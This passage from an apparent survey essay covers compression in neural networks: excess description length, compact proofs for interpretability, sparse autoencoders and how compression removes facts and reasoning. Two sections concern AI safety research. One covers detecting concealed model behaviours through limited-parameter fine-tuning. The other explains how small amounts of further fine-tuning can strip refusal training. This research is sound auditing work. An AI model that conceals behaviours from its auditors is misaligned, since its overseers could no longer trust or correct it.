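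EDL per example may also fall from the start when a model is learning a new ability. Learning curves often follow a power law, in which the excess loss after $i$ examples is proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. EDL per example is then roughly proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. An initial rise is therefore fairly good evidence of teaching, once format learning is excluded, but a steady fall is weak evidence of elicitation. The total number of bits distinguishes teaching from elicitation better, although nobody has derived a general threshold for it.

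### Whether the signs appeared

Donoway and colleagues refer to a companion paper with experiments, which appears to be *Bits That Count*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Both papers report the signs that distinguish elicitation from teaching. Donoway and colleagues' preview of the experiments covers arithmetic and reasoning tasks on Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion weights, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and a model trained on simple children's stories. EDL per token fell steadily with dataset size for elicitation and rose at first for teaching. When the team shuffled the labels at random, EDL dropped to nearly zero. *Bits That Count* adds reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following, and reports that a few bits from a single example were often enough for a model to reach a large part of its best performance.

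For most abilities, nobody knows beforehand whether a pretrained model has them, so the evidence could easily become circular, with a task counted as elicitation because it needs few bits and the low count then taken as confirmation. One experiment avoids this by first teaching a model a related skill, such as multiplication written with an operator sign, and then fine-tuning it on the target task. The researchers knew the model had the related skill because they had taught it themselves. The target task, which had looked like teaching without this first step, now looked like elicitation and took about 10 to 100 times less information. This is good evidence that EDL responds to what a model already knows, at least for skills this narrow.

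The results on low-rank adapters are harder to interpret. Donoway and colleagues report that training only an adapter's added numbers falls behind full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trainable number in elicitation, and above 1 bit in teaching. An adapter with a million trainable numbers would thus fall behind after 10,000 to 100,000 bits in elicitation, but only after more than a million in teaching. Since the adapter can hold a million bits when learning something new, something other than storage must limit it in elicitation. Donoway and colleagues leave the theoretical reason open.

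Another approach limits the length of the description directly by restricting how many weights may change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fine-tuned one. At 32 bits each, 100 parameters take 3,200 bits, or 400 bytes, plus a short random seed to identify them. Anyone with the pretrained model could reproduce that share of the improvement from this message. Unlike EDL, this is an explicit code for the change in the model, so its length is a firm upper limit on the information needed to describe that change.

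*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) uses the same idea to test for behaviour that a model conceals. The method fine-tunes a model on examples of a suspected behaviour for 100 steps, once with all weights free to change and several times with only a random fraction free. Every 10 steps, another language model judges how strongly the behaviour appears in answers to new prompts. The measure is the score from restricted fine-tuning divided by the score from full fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning gives a score of 0.8 and fine-tuning a small fraction of the weights gives 0.4, the ratio is 0.5. A comparable model believed not to have the behaviour might have a ratio of only 0.1, which would suggest that the first model already had the behaviour before fine-tuning.

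Investigators must already suspect a particular behaviour, since they have to write examples of it, and they need a control model that lacks it. A high ratio may mean only that pretraining taught the model the components of the behaviour, as it teaches most models to write both polite and rude replies.

### Why fine-tuned behaviour might give way first

If a few bits are enough to bring out an ability, a few may also be enough to stop a model refusing harmful requests. Developers train models to refuse such requests after pretraining, and further fine-tuning can remove this behaviour, sometimes by accident. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain this with an argument based on compression. They use "elasticity" to mean a fine-tuned model's tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour under further fine-tuning.

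The argument treats a model as a compressor of all its training text, which contains far more pretraining text than alignment examples. Suppose one pattern saves 0.1 bits per token on a billion tokens of pretraining text, and another saves one bit per token on a million tokens of alignment data. The first saves 100 million bits in total and the second saves one million. A compressor with room for only one of them keeps the first, even though the second saves ten times as much per token. The theory also predicts that when something disturbs the model, its compression of each dataset changes in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. If pretraining used 10,000 times as much text, compression of the alignment data would worsen about 10,000 times as much as compression of the pretraining text.

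*Language Models Resist Alignment* reports experiments in which aligned models reverted under further fine-tuning, more strongly when they were larger or had seen more pretraining data. The effect of pretraining data is more informative because the theory specifically predicts it. The paper leaves to later work how much data the effect requires and exactly how it grows with the number of weights. The proof also assumes a particular form for the probability distribution over texts, which the paper says needs empirical study. Because of the cost, the team did not track the effect systematically through all stages of pretraining and alignment.

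A more basic gap in the compression argument is that the sender of a two-part message chooses the model that gives the shortest total for all the data, whereas further fine-tuning minimises the loss on the new examples alone. The sizes of the pretraining and alignment datasets can matter only through the weights they produced, so the theory needs to explain how gradient descent preserves the larger dataset's patterns. Rofin and colleagues' work on overtraining also conflicts with the argument in one respect, because models with longer pretraining lose more of their general abilities during fine-tuning. Both findings could be true if style and values revert while skills decay, but a theory based only on dataset size does not distinguish style and values from skills.

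EDL suggests another explanation. Alignment training may mostly elicit a way of answering that the model already learned in pretraining. If so, it would add few bits, and a few more would be enough to elicit a different way of answering. Alignment would then be fragile even if the two datasets were the same size.

The experiment in which researchers first taught a skill could help decide between the explanations. Researchers could teach a related skill to only one of two copies of a model, train both copies on the same behaviour with the same number of examples, and then fine-tune both on unrelated text. Teaching the related skill would have to take so little data that the sizes of the datasets stay almost the same. If elasticity is the explanation, the behaviour should fade about equally fast in both copies. If it fades faster in the copy that was taught the related skill, and so needed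 fewer bits to learn the behaviour, the number of bits absorbed matters more than the size of the dataset.

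## Explanations measured by their length

Regret and excess description length measure how many bits a network absorbed, but not what it does with them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a network does by working out, in human terms, which algorithm its weights carry out. Some of them regard their work as compression too. They think understanding a network means describing its workings briefly without losing accuracy.

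An explanation can sound right and still be wrong, so this view needs a way to score explanations. Jason Gross, whose background is in mathematically verified software, proposes using proofs. In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, a March 2025 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, he said that an explanation can be turned into a proof about the network's performance. A shorter proof means the explanation compresses more, and a stronger guarantee means it is more accurate.

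### The largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on very small Transformers. Each has one attention head and no feed-forward layer, and is trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The team trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points, and the networks averaged 99.92% accuracy.

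There are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so anyone can prove a network's accuracy by running it on all of them. This brute-force proof gives the exact figure and requires no understanding of the network. However, each further number in the input makes the proof more than 64 times longer. By the paper's formula for the number of operations, ten numbers would take roughly $2\times10^{25}$, about as many as outside estimates give for training GPT-4. Running the network on only half of the inputs takes half the computation and can prove a lower bound on accuracy of up to 50%. By this standard, an explanation is valuable if it leads to a better proof than such a partial check.

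The team analysed one network and then confirmed that the others work the same way. The attention head gives each number a score that rises by about 1.24 each time the number increases by 1, whatever the last number in the input is. Attention grows exponentially with the score, so 41 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as 40. The head then copies the number it attends to. Copying is unreliable only for numbers below about 7, which matters only when all four numbers in the input are that small, as they are in about 0.01% of cases.

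Each proof consists of a program that computes a lower bound on the network's accuracy from its weights, and a written argument that this bound never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The team measures the proof's length by the number of operations the program performs, not counting the time it took to study the network.

The first shortcut relies only on the fact that the network gets its answer by attending to a single number. The head outputs a weighted average of what it copies, so if neither 5 nor 20 alone can change the answer from 63, a mixture of the two cannot either. The program therefore needs to check only inputs with at most three different values: the largest, the last (where the network reads off its answer) and one other.

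Even shorter proofs do not check every combination of three numbers. They treat all sufficiently small numbers as one group, assume the worst member of the group, and bound each part of the network separately. Done carelessly, this gives a much weaker guarantee than necessary. Suppose one part of the network adds $y$ to the right answer's lead and another adds $10-y$, where $y$ lies between 0 and 10. The lead is always 10, but adding the two separate worst cases gives 0. Moving the predictable part of the second contribution into the first before bounding them brings the worst case back to 10. This trick, which relies on knowing which parts vary with which numbers, raised one guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%.

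The team wrote 102 proof strategies: brute force, the version with three values, and 100 variants of the shorter kind. These are typical results, averaged over the 151 networks:

| What the program goes through | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Combinations of two numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
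| Combinations of two numbers, with the cheapest bounds on approximation errors | 2 million | 28.3% |

A little understanding makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Shortening the proof further lowers the guarantee much more. The proof in the last row loses most of the guarantee but is barely shorter, because most of the work is now in a different step, checking that the head copies correctly. The team found no way to shorten that step.

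Gross and colleagues conclude that shorter proofs both require and provide understanding. As evidence, they count the free numbers that each proof leaves unexplained, which fall from about a billion for brute force to between 4,000 and 16,000 for the others. The link between a proof's length and this count is partly built in, because a program with more unexplained numbers to go through has more to compute. Their evidence on accuracy is more independent. The explanation treats the attention scores as varying in a single direction, which is more accurate for some of the 151 networks than for others. When the proof strategy was the same, the guarantee tended to be better where the explanation fitted better, though even in the clearest case the fit accounted for only about 41% of the variation.

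Unlike the compression bounds for language models, these guarantees cover every possible input of one particular network, so they involve no sampling error. But they concern average accuracy, and a guarantee of 95.3% allows almost 800,000 wrong answers. Gross replies that these proofs sort inputs into cases, so the same method can weight dangerous cases more heavily, although the guarantee may then be much weaker.

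### Noise that nobody can explain away

The main obstacle to shorter proofs is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. Each consists of one strong direction, which the explanation covers, and a small remainder that looks random. In the real network these remainders stay small when multiplied together. Bounding the error without doing the multiplication requires assuming that the remainders combine in the worst possible way, which gives a bound orders of magnitude larger than the error itself.

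The same effect appears when a thousand random contributions of plus or minus 0.01 are added together. The total is typically about 0.3 in magnitude, because most of them cancel. Without an explanation of why they cancel, we can only guarantee that the total is at most 10 in magnitude. There may be no short explanation, since the contributions may cancel simply because they are unrelated to one another.

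Gross told Filan about two ways to handle a network's noise. The first is to fine-tune the network to suppress the noise, then prove things about the altered network. The second is to estimate the noisy parts from random samples instead of using strict proof for them. He thinks the second approach is promising but had not tried it.

Proofs can rank rival explanations of the same network despite noise. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends proofs as a test for any account of a mechanism, however researchers arrived at it, because they favour explanations that are both accurate and simple. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applies this test to networks that learned to combine elements of a group, such as two rearrangements of five objects. Earlier researchers had explained such networks differently. The paper's new, more complete explanation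 led to shorter proofs of tighter guarantees than the earlier explanations did.

A failed proof can also show what an explanation is missing. In a network for modular addition, Gross and other collaborators found that the neurons together approximate an integral by adding up the areas of boxes under a curve. The guarantee was poor because they knew where the network places its boxes, but not why the overestimates and underestimates cancel as well as they do.

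### Proofs about language models

People wrote the proofs by hand in these small cases. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), which Gross also worked on, looks for a way to produce them automatically for language models. It starts from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that represents a model's internal activity as a few active features out of many. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that describes many layers at once with one shared list of features.

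The proof first assumes that the crosscoder describes the model perfectly and then limits how wrong this can be. If $\varepsilon_{l-1}$ is the largest possible error at one layer, the next layer can magnify it by at most some factor $K_l$ and adds a new error $\tau_l$ of its own:

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \tau_l .$$

If every step could triple the error, ten steps could multiply it by 59,049. Compounding of this kind made the guarantees for whole models vacuous, but not those for a single feed-forward layer.

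The new error $\tau_l$ is more informative. A proof saves work only if it can send each feature, rather than each example, through the model separately, which is valid only if features do not affect one another. The team therefore measured how much features interact. In a model with 33 million weights that writes simple children's stories, the strongest feature at a neuron accounted for 30% of the neuron's total input on average. Adding a penalty to the crosscoder's training raised this share to 60% and barely reduced how accurately the crosscoder reconstructed the model's activity.

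They then deleted everything except the strongest feature at each neuron in the second layer. With a moderate penalty, this kept 63% of the performance that the full set of features recovers, compared with 10% without the penalty. A stronger penalty halved the performance that the full set recovers. The reconstructions also got worse with depth, recovering over 90% of performance in the first layer and 13% in the last.

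Even a better crosscoder might not give a short proof. The program has to compare every pair of features, and Gross conceded to Filan that this could take as long as brute force. He does not expect compact proofs about the largest models as companies now deploy them, and thinks developers would first have to adapt a model to fit a partial explanation.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, aim for a smaller guarantee on larger models. They try to limit how far a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction can be from the model's activity across a whole region of inputs around a given sentence. They also study transcoders, which imitate a feed-forward layer instead of reconstructing activity. For GPT-2 they could certify a limit at every layer, but the limits were weaker in later layers. When they used attacks to search for bad inputs, they found larger errors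 in those layers too, so the weaker limits are not due only to a weak method of proof.

They also replaced a single word with a synonym and compared the 20 strongest features before and after. For GPT-2's autoencoder, only about 11 of the 20 stayed the same on average, and about 8 or 9 in the worst layer. In their illustration, the original sentence's features lead an auditor to read "culture" as growing a pathogen, while the features after the change suggest workplace culture. Training the autoencoder for easier verification cut the certified error at the layer they tested by about 90%, but they could still prove survival for only two or three of the top 20 features. This is partly due to GPT-2 itself, whose next-token prediction changes after 21% of the one-word substitutions. The certificates also treat each layer separately, because the method cannot yet follow the whole region of inputs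 through the model.

### Choosing features by description length

Researchers usually train sparse autoencoders to reconstruct activity accurately with few active features. Ayonrinde and Pearce (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, point out that these two aims alone favour ever wider dictionaries in which ever fewer features are active. In the limit, a dictionary could contain one feature for every example, and each example would activate only its own. This is as sparse as possible, but the dictionary would be a list of memorised cases.

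One proposal is to choose an autoencoder by description length. A sender describes the network's activity by stating which features are active, how strongly, and what error remains. Naming one feature out of a million takes about 20 bits, while naming one out of a thousand takes about 10, so this measure penalises wide dictionaries. A full two-part code also includes the bits needed to describe the dictionary itself.

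MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. Suppose each pixel value or feature strength takes 4 bits, and three imaginary dictionaries reproduce the images equally well:

| Dictionary | Features | Active per image | Bits for the dictionary | Bits per image | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pixels | 784 | 150 | 2.5 million | 1,147 | 71 million |
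| Line segments | 200 | 15 | 0.6 million | 134 | 8.6 million |
| Whole digits | 60,000 | 1 | 188 million | 20 | 189 million |

Description length favours the line segments, although sparsity alone would favour the whole digits. Even if correcting the segments' errors took another 500 bits per image, their total description would still be the shortest, at about 39 million bits. Ayonrinde and Pearce found the same ranking when they trained autoencoders on MNIST, where substantial line segments were better features than memorised digits or tiny fragments.

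In language models, the corresponding problem is feature splitting. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues give the example of a "scientist" feature that splits into Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer when the dictionary gets wider (*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, 2026). They argue that the finest level of an explanation should match the finest structure the network learned, though a coarser level may suit some purposes.

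The level of detail that description length favours depends on the amount of data. If a separate feature for Einstein takes 6,000 bits to store and saves 10 bits each time his name comes up, it shortens the total description once he has been mentioned more than 600 times. With enough text, even very narrow features become worthwhile, although the model has not changed. The criterion stops a dictionary from memorising a fixed set of examples, but it does not identify one correct level of detail.

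### Taking the weights apart

Features describe a network's activity and leave open how the weights produce it. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, apply description length to the weights instead. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, splits the weights into a sum of components, each of which should carry out one mechanism. It minimises three quantities together:

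- the difference between the original weights and the sum of the components
- the change in output when only the few components that seem to matter for an input are active
- the rank of each component, so that each one is simple

A short list of simple components describes what the network does with one input. The components add up to the original weights, so the network's performance does not drop. The drawback is the amount of computing required, because each component can be as large as the network.

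The team tested the method on toy networks whose mechanisms they knew in advance. One of these computes 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, so no neuron is dedicated to a single function. The method found components that largely correspond to the individual functions, including some spread over two layers. These tests show that the method can recover known mechanisms, but not that the mechanisms of larger networks can be separated so neatly.

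The original method was slow and sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) replaced it with *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, which splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces. For each input, the method learns how far each piece can be turned down, then tests this by turning the supposedly unimportant pieces down by random amounts. If the output stays the same, those pieces were not needed. The new method recovered the known mechanisms more exactly and worked on slightly larger, though still toy, networks.

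Gross told Filan that parameter decomposition and crosscoders come closest to what compact proofs need, because both are meant to explain a whole network on all of its data. He argues that explaining one behaviour on a few examples saves little time, since running the network on those examples would be about as quick.

### Networks trained to have few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make small language models easier to take apart by forcing most of their weights to be zero during training. They trained the models on Python code, and in the sparsest ones only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has few enough connections for a person to follow.

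The team trained the sparse models on the ordinary loss, with a limit on the number of non-zero weights. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it. They replaced the output of every deleted part with its average value so that those parts could not contribute to the task. At the same loss on ordinary text, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in normal, dense models.

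One circuit determines whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. An early neuron detects quotation marks, and another detects their type. An attention head later uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string. Another circuit computes how deeply nested a list is by averaging signals from the opening brackets over the text. The researchers reasoned that a long list would dilute this average, and found that long lists do cause the model to make errors. A confirmed prediction like this is better evidence that they understand the circuit than the circuit's small size.

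Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability, and the team could not go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. At a fixed model size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits simpler but reduced the model's ability. Larger models had both simpler circuits and greater ability, but only within this small range of sizes. The researchers also tried linking a sparse model to an existing dense one to explain the dense one, with preliminary results.

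The sparse models' files are not especially short, because when one weight in a thousand is non-zero, recording each non-zero weight's position takes about 11 bits in addition to its value. The zeros make a single computation easier to follow, which matters more to a reader than the model's total size.

### What a model keeps of its input

Another line of research measures compression in a network's internal activity without trying to name any features. It rests on the information bottleneck, a theory that Tishby and colleagues introduced in 2000 and applied to deep learning in 2015. Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ the answer and $Z$ the network's internal representation of the input. Mutual information, written $I(X;Z)$, is the number of bits that one of two quantities reveals about the other on average. The best representation minimises

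$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Y;Z),$$

where $\beta$ sets how much a bit about the answer is worth. Suppose the input is one of eight playing cards, four red and four black, and the answer is the colour. A representation that records the exact card holds 3 bits about the input and 1 bit about the answer. One that records only the colour holds 1 bit about each, so it has dropped everything irrelevant.

Tishby predicted that networks first gather information about the answer and then discard irrelevant information about the input, and that this second phase makes them generalise. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported both phases in small networks in 2017. Two studies from 2019 raised doubts. Saxe and colleagues showed that the choice of non-linear function in the neurons can produce the second phase, and Goldfeld and colleagues showed that networks can generalise without this phase.

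Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting*, looked for the two phases in large language models. They estimate information by comparing the direction of each of a model's internal vectors with a fixed set of random directions. They measure how well a model compresses by dividing $I(Y;Z)$ by $I(X;Z)$, which gives 1/3 for the first representation of the cards and 1 for the second. In the OLMo2 model with 7 billion weights, the representations first expanded and then slowly approached a ratio of 1 as the loss levelled off. Smaller models compressed poorly late in training. Across six families of models, better compression by this measure correlated with better results on six benchmarks.

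The measurement does not establish that such models compress their data optimally. Most contexts occur only once, so Conklin and colleagues could not estimate information about whole contexts and used single tokens as $X$ and $Y$ for most results. A ratio of 1 is the upper limit only if $X$ contains everything the model has read. A representation that draws on earlier words can hold information about the next token that the latest token lacks, which raises the ratio without improving compression. Their strongest reported correlation with benchmark results, 0.76 across 47 models, is for how much information the representations contain about which of two answers people prefer, not for optimal compression.

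The theory originally assumed a fixed mapping from inputs to representations. A network that learns this mapping from its data can memorise the data and still appear to compress. A corrected version of the theory therefore adds a term for how much the learned part of the network depends on the training data. Yang and colleagues prove that this term is at most the description length of the weights.

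### Short and intelligible

The shortest file that encodes a network would be unreadable. It would look like random bits, because a better code could remove any visible pattern. Quantizing a model shrinks its file but doesn't make its algorithm any easier to see.

Conversely, making a network readable often makes it longer. The feed-forward part of one layer in GPT-2 small has about 4.7 million weights. An autoencoder with 24,576 features for the same layer needs about 37.7 million, eight times as many, and its features also need labels that a person can read. Gross accepts this but denies that it counts against his view. He told Filan that an explanation should compress the work of following the network through all of its inputs, not the network itself. With an autoencoder, each input involves only a few features, so there may be less to follow even though there are more weights.

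He gives another reason for the distinction. If a network finds the largest number perfectly, "it computes the maximum" completely describes its outputs in a few words, but leaves out how this particular network does it. A proof about the network needs more than this description, because it must connect the claim to the weights.

That answer rules out empty explanations, but it makes the length of a proof a poor measure of how much a person has to understand. Two sentences are enough to explain that the four-number network attends most to the largest number and copies what it attends to. The proof takes millions of operations, and Gross says that essentially all of the work in such proofs goes into error terms. He compares this to explaining how a body grows. A proof that it will grow would also have to show that nothing in the body acts like any known poison, which no biology textbook does.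 A long proof may therefore mean that the explanation is bad, or only that the noise around a good explanation is hard to rule out.

Ayonrinde and Pearce also require that people can understand each feature separately and that the features' contributions simply add up, which brevity does not guarantee. A code in which the meaning of one feature depended on all the others might be shorter, but nobody could read it. Researchers who look for low-rank components or circuits with few connections likewise first choose a form of description that they expect people to follow, then look for the shortest description in that form. Comparing lengths can show which of two dictionaries is more wasteful, but not whether a dictionary was the right kind of description.

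A more direct test would be to give people several equally accurate explanations of the same behaviour, varying in length, and ask them to predict what the network will do with unfamiliar inputs. If shorter explanations consistently led to better predictions, length would be a good stand-in for understanding. The bracket circuit passed an informal version of this test, but the people who made the prediction had also found the circuit.

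## What compression removes from a language model

Besides comparing descriptions of a network, researchers can damage it and see what it can no longer do. If compression destroys some abilities before others, the order may show how the network stores each one.

Compression is likely to remove facts before grammar. Grammar affects nearly every sentence, so a compression method that keeps the average loss low has to preserve it. But suppose a fact matters for only one token in ten million, and removing it raises the loss on that token by 10 bits. The average loss then rises by only a millionth of a bit per token, so removing 100,000 such facts would raise it by 0.1 bits.

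### Facts: erased or out of reach

Early tests agreed with this expectation. *Compressing LLMs* (2023), which mainly tested the chat model Vicuna, found that compression considerably harmed knowledge from pretraining, but compressed models did quite well when the prompt supplied the relevant knowledge. Compression apparently harms the ability to recall a fact more than the ability to use one given in the prompt.

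A model that fails to recall a fact may still contain it. Hoang, Cho and colleagues (2023) set out two conjectures in *Do Compressed LLMs Forget Knowledge?*: either compression erases facts and the model must relearn them, or it displaces them, so that they remain in the weights but ordinary questions no longer retrieve them.

To decide between these, the team compressed two open models, Llama-7b and OPT-6.7b, by quantizing them to 3 bits or pruning half of their weights. They then tried to repair the models in two ways. LoRA adds trainable weights, which could store lost facts again. A trained prompt puts adjustable vectors before the input and leaves the weights unchanged, so it could only redirect the model to facts it still has. Both methods used the same 41 million tokens of general text. The team also built a version with two trained prompts, in which the model's attention selects one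 for each input.

These are the scores for Llama-7b at 3 bits, with the LoRA setting that had the best average:

| Repair | Trained numbers | World knowledge | Language understanding | All nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50.6% | 63.1% | 57.6% |
| LoRA | 8.9 million | 50.8% | 64.0% | 58.1% |
| One trained prompt | 0.4 million | 51.8% | 63.6% | 58.4% |
| Two trained prompts | 0.6 million | 52.2% | 63.9% | 58.8% |

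Prompts helped more than LoRA on world knowledge, with far fewer trained parameters, and Hoang and colleagues conclude that compression mostly displaces facts. The results for the pruned Llama-7b support this less. LoRA raised the model's score on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, from 28.9% to as much as 33.3%, while the two prompts raised it only to 30.4%. At 3 bits, the prompts had done better on the same questions.

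The gains are also small, averaging about one percentage point after quantization and 0.4 after pruning. The comparison has no control in which an uncompressed model also gets a trained prompt. A prompt might teach a model to answer in the expected form, which would raise its score even if compression had displaced nothing. LoRA doesn't clearly test for erasure either, because general text contains few of the facts in a trivia quiz, and training on it could hardly have restored them if they were gone. The facts that neither the prompt nor LoRA recovered may well have been erased.

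A better test would retrain the compressed model on half of the facts it no longer gave correctly, then test it on the other half. The retraining text could not have supplied those answers, so if the model gave them correctly, it must still have contained them after compression.

Newer studies describe which facts models lose first. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) examines four models after rounding their activations, the numbers that pass between layers, to 4 bits. Even under the paper's best setting, each model lost 139 to 164 answers it had previously got right and gained only 44 to 58. Each model was most likely to lose facts that few of the other three knew. This relation was at least five standard errors from zero in every model, which suggests that rarity matters in its own right, and not only because models may be less sure of rare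 facts.

The paper's summary that "knowledge is removed, not reshuffled" goes further than the counts support. A random disturbance can easily turn a right answer into a wrong one but rarely does the reverse, because there are many more wrong answers. Losses would therefore outnumber gains even if the model still held every fact. When a method rounds only the activations, the weights do not change, so every fact is still there.

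*Through a Compressed Lens* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) tested three common quantization methods. They usually weakened factual recall modestly, with larger losses in smaller models. Lower precision did not always do more harm, and quantization occasionally improved recall. Rounding a model's weights cannot add facts to it, so any real improvement must come from easier access to facts it already had.

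### Reasoning and memory in DeepSeek-R1

Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, compared the loss of facts with the loss of reasoning. They studied DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, and four smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from it. They used four tests:

- AIME 2024, with 30 competition mathematics problems
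- FOLIO, with 203 conclusions to judge as true, false or uncertain
- Temporal Sequences, with 250 multiple-choice questions about when a person was free to do something
- MuSiQue, with 100 questions that require combining several facts, which the models had to answer from memory

DeepSeek-R1 itself kept most of its reasoning accuracy when quantized. A version with most of its weights at 2.51 bits averaged 84.8% on the three reasoning tests, against 83.1% for the original. At 1.58 bits the average was 78.7%. The MuSiQue score, which measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct answer, fell from 27.5 for the original to 24.4 at 2.51 bits and 22.3 at 1.58 bits.

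Pruning did more damage. The next table shows the distilled Llama model with 70 billion weights, tested once at each level:

| Weights removed | MuSiQue | AIME | FOLIO | Temporal Sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.8 | 63.3% | 78.8% | 100% |
| 30% | 21.4 | 63.3% | 79.3% | 99.6% |
| 40% | 13.8 | 56.7% | 73.9% | 98.8% |
| 50% | 12.8 | 26.7% | 70.9% | 97.2% |
| 60% | 6.4 | 0% | 65.0% | 95.6% |
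| 70% | 2.2 | 0% | 49.8% | 15.6% |

As compression increased, factual recall declined first, then performance on competition mathematics, and performance on the two easier reasoning tests lasted longest. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the number of weights matters more for knowledge than for reasoning. For tasks that depend on facts, they therefore recommend quantization, which keeps every weight, and advise against pruning and distillation.

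Comparing the two distilled Llama models supports the first part of this. The 8-billion-weight model scores 79% lower than the 70-billion-weight model on MuSiQue, which tests factual memory, but only 36% lower on AIME, which tests mathematics. The advice about quantization holds at 4 bits but not at 3. Quantizing the larger model to 3 bits with GPTQ reduced its factual memory more than pruning half its weights did, but reduced its mathematical ability less. Its average MuSiQue score over three runs fell to 11.9, compared with 13.5 after pruning, while its AIME score fell to 46.7%, compared with 23.3% after pruning.

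The order also varied between models. In the distilled Qwen model with 32 billion weights, pruning half of the weights cut the AIME score from 66.7% to 30.0% but left the MuSiQue score at about 9. The model answered few MuSiQue questions correctly even before pruning, so that score could not fall far. The tests are also small, with one AIME problem worth 3.3 percentage points.

### The matrices that mattered most

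Zhang and colleagues also looked for the weight matrices that reasoning depends on most. They had GPT-4o mark passages in the models' answers that showed one of four behaviours: backtracking, expressing uncertainty, testing an example or adding knowledge. For each matrix, they subtracted its average output over whole texts from its average output in the marked passages. They then used gradients to estimate how much shifting the output in the direction of this difference would change the loss on those passages, and treated matrices with larger estimated changes as more important.

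In the distilled Llama model with 8 billion weights, the highest score went to the up-projection in the last layer, one of the matrices that expand the signal inside a feed-forward block. The corresponding matrix also stood out in the distilled Qwen model with 7 billion weights. To check the scores, the team rounded one matrix at a time to 3 bits. Rounding the last up-projection, which contains 0.7% of the Llama model's weights, lowered average accuracy on the three reasoning tests from 65.2% to 48.9%.

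The check also showed that the method had missed one of the most sensitive parts of the model. The up-projection in the first layer ranked last among the 32 up-projections, yet rounding it lowered the average almost as far, to 50.5%, and cut the AIME score to 6.7%, the lowest for any matrix tested.

Sensitivity does not show where reasoning takes place either. Errors in the first layer affect every later layer, and no layer comes after the last to correct its errors, so damage to either could harm almost any ability. Protecting a sensitive layer can still help, whatever the cause of its sensitivity. Keeping the last feed-forward block at 16 bits while quantizing the rest of the Llama model to 3 bits raised average accuracy from 46.0% to 52.6%, although this block holds only about 2% of the weights and the MuSiQue score barely changed.

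### The same answer for different reasons

A compressed model can also keep its answers and reach them differently. Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, looked for this in five image classifiers, which they quantized to 8 and 4 bits. The classifiers told pizza from steak, or motorbikes from bicycles. Two standard methods produced heatmaps of the image regions behind each prediction. Grad-CAM uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, while LIME changes the image many times and records how the prediction responds. This table gives the correlation between heatmaps before and after quantization:

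| Network | Grad-CAM, 8 bits | Grad-CAM, 4 bits | LIME, 8 bits | LIME, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| VGG19 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| ResNet18 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

Rabbi and colleagues report that accuracy fell only slightly, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the changes in EfficientNet-B0. They also tested whether the regions highlighted in the heatmaps mattered to the network, by removing them from the image or restoring them and measuring the network's confidence. Most heatmaps did about as well on this test after quantization as before, even where they looked quite different.

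Heatmaps can change a great deal without any change in the answers, so the new heatmap may not mean that the quantized network uses different evidence. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) proves that for any two-class model one can build another that gives the same labels everywhere but has arbitrarily different gradients almost everywhere. For example, suppose a classifier answers "yes" when its score is positive. The scores $x$ and $x + 0.001\sin(1000x)$ always give the same answer and never differ by more than 0.001. But the slope of the first is always 1 and the slope of the second varies between 0 and 2, so an explanation based on slopes would make the two models look very different.

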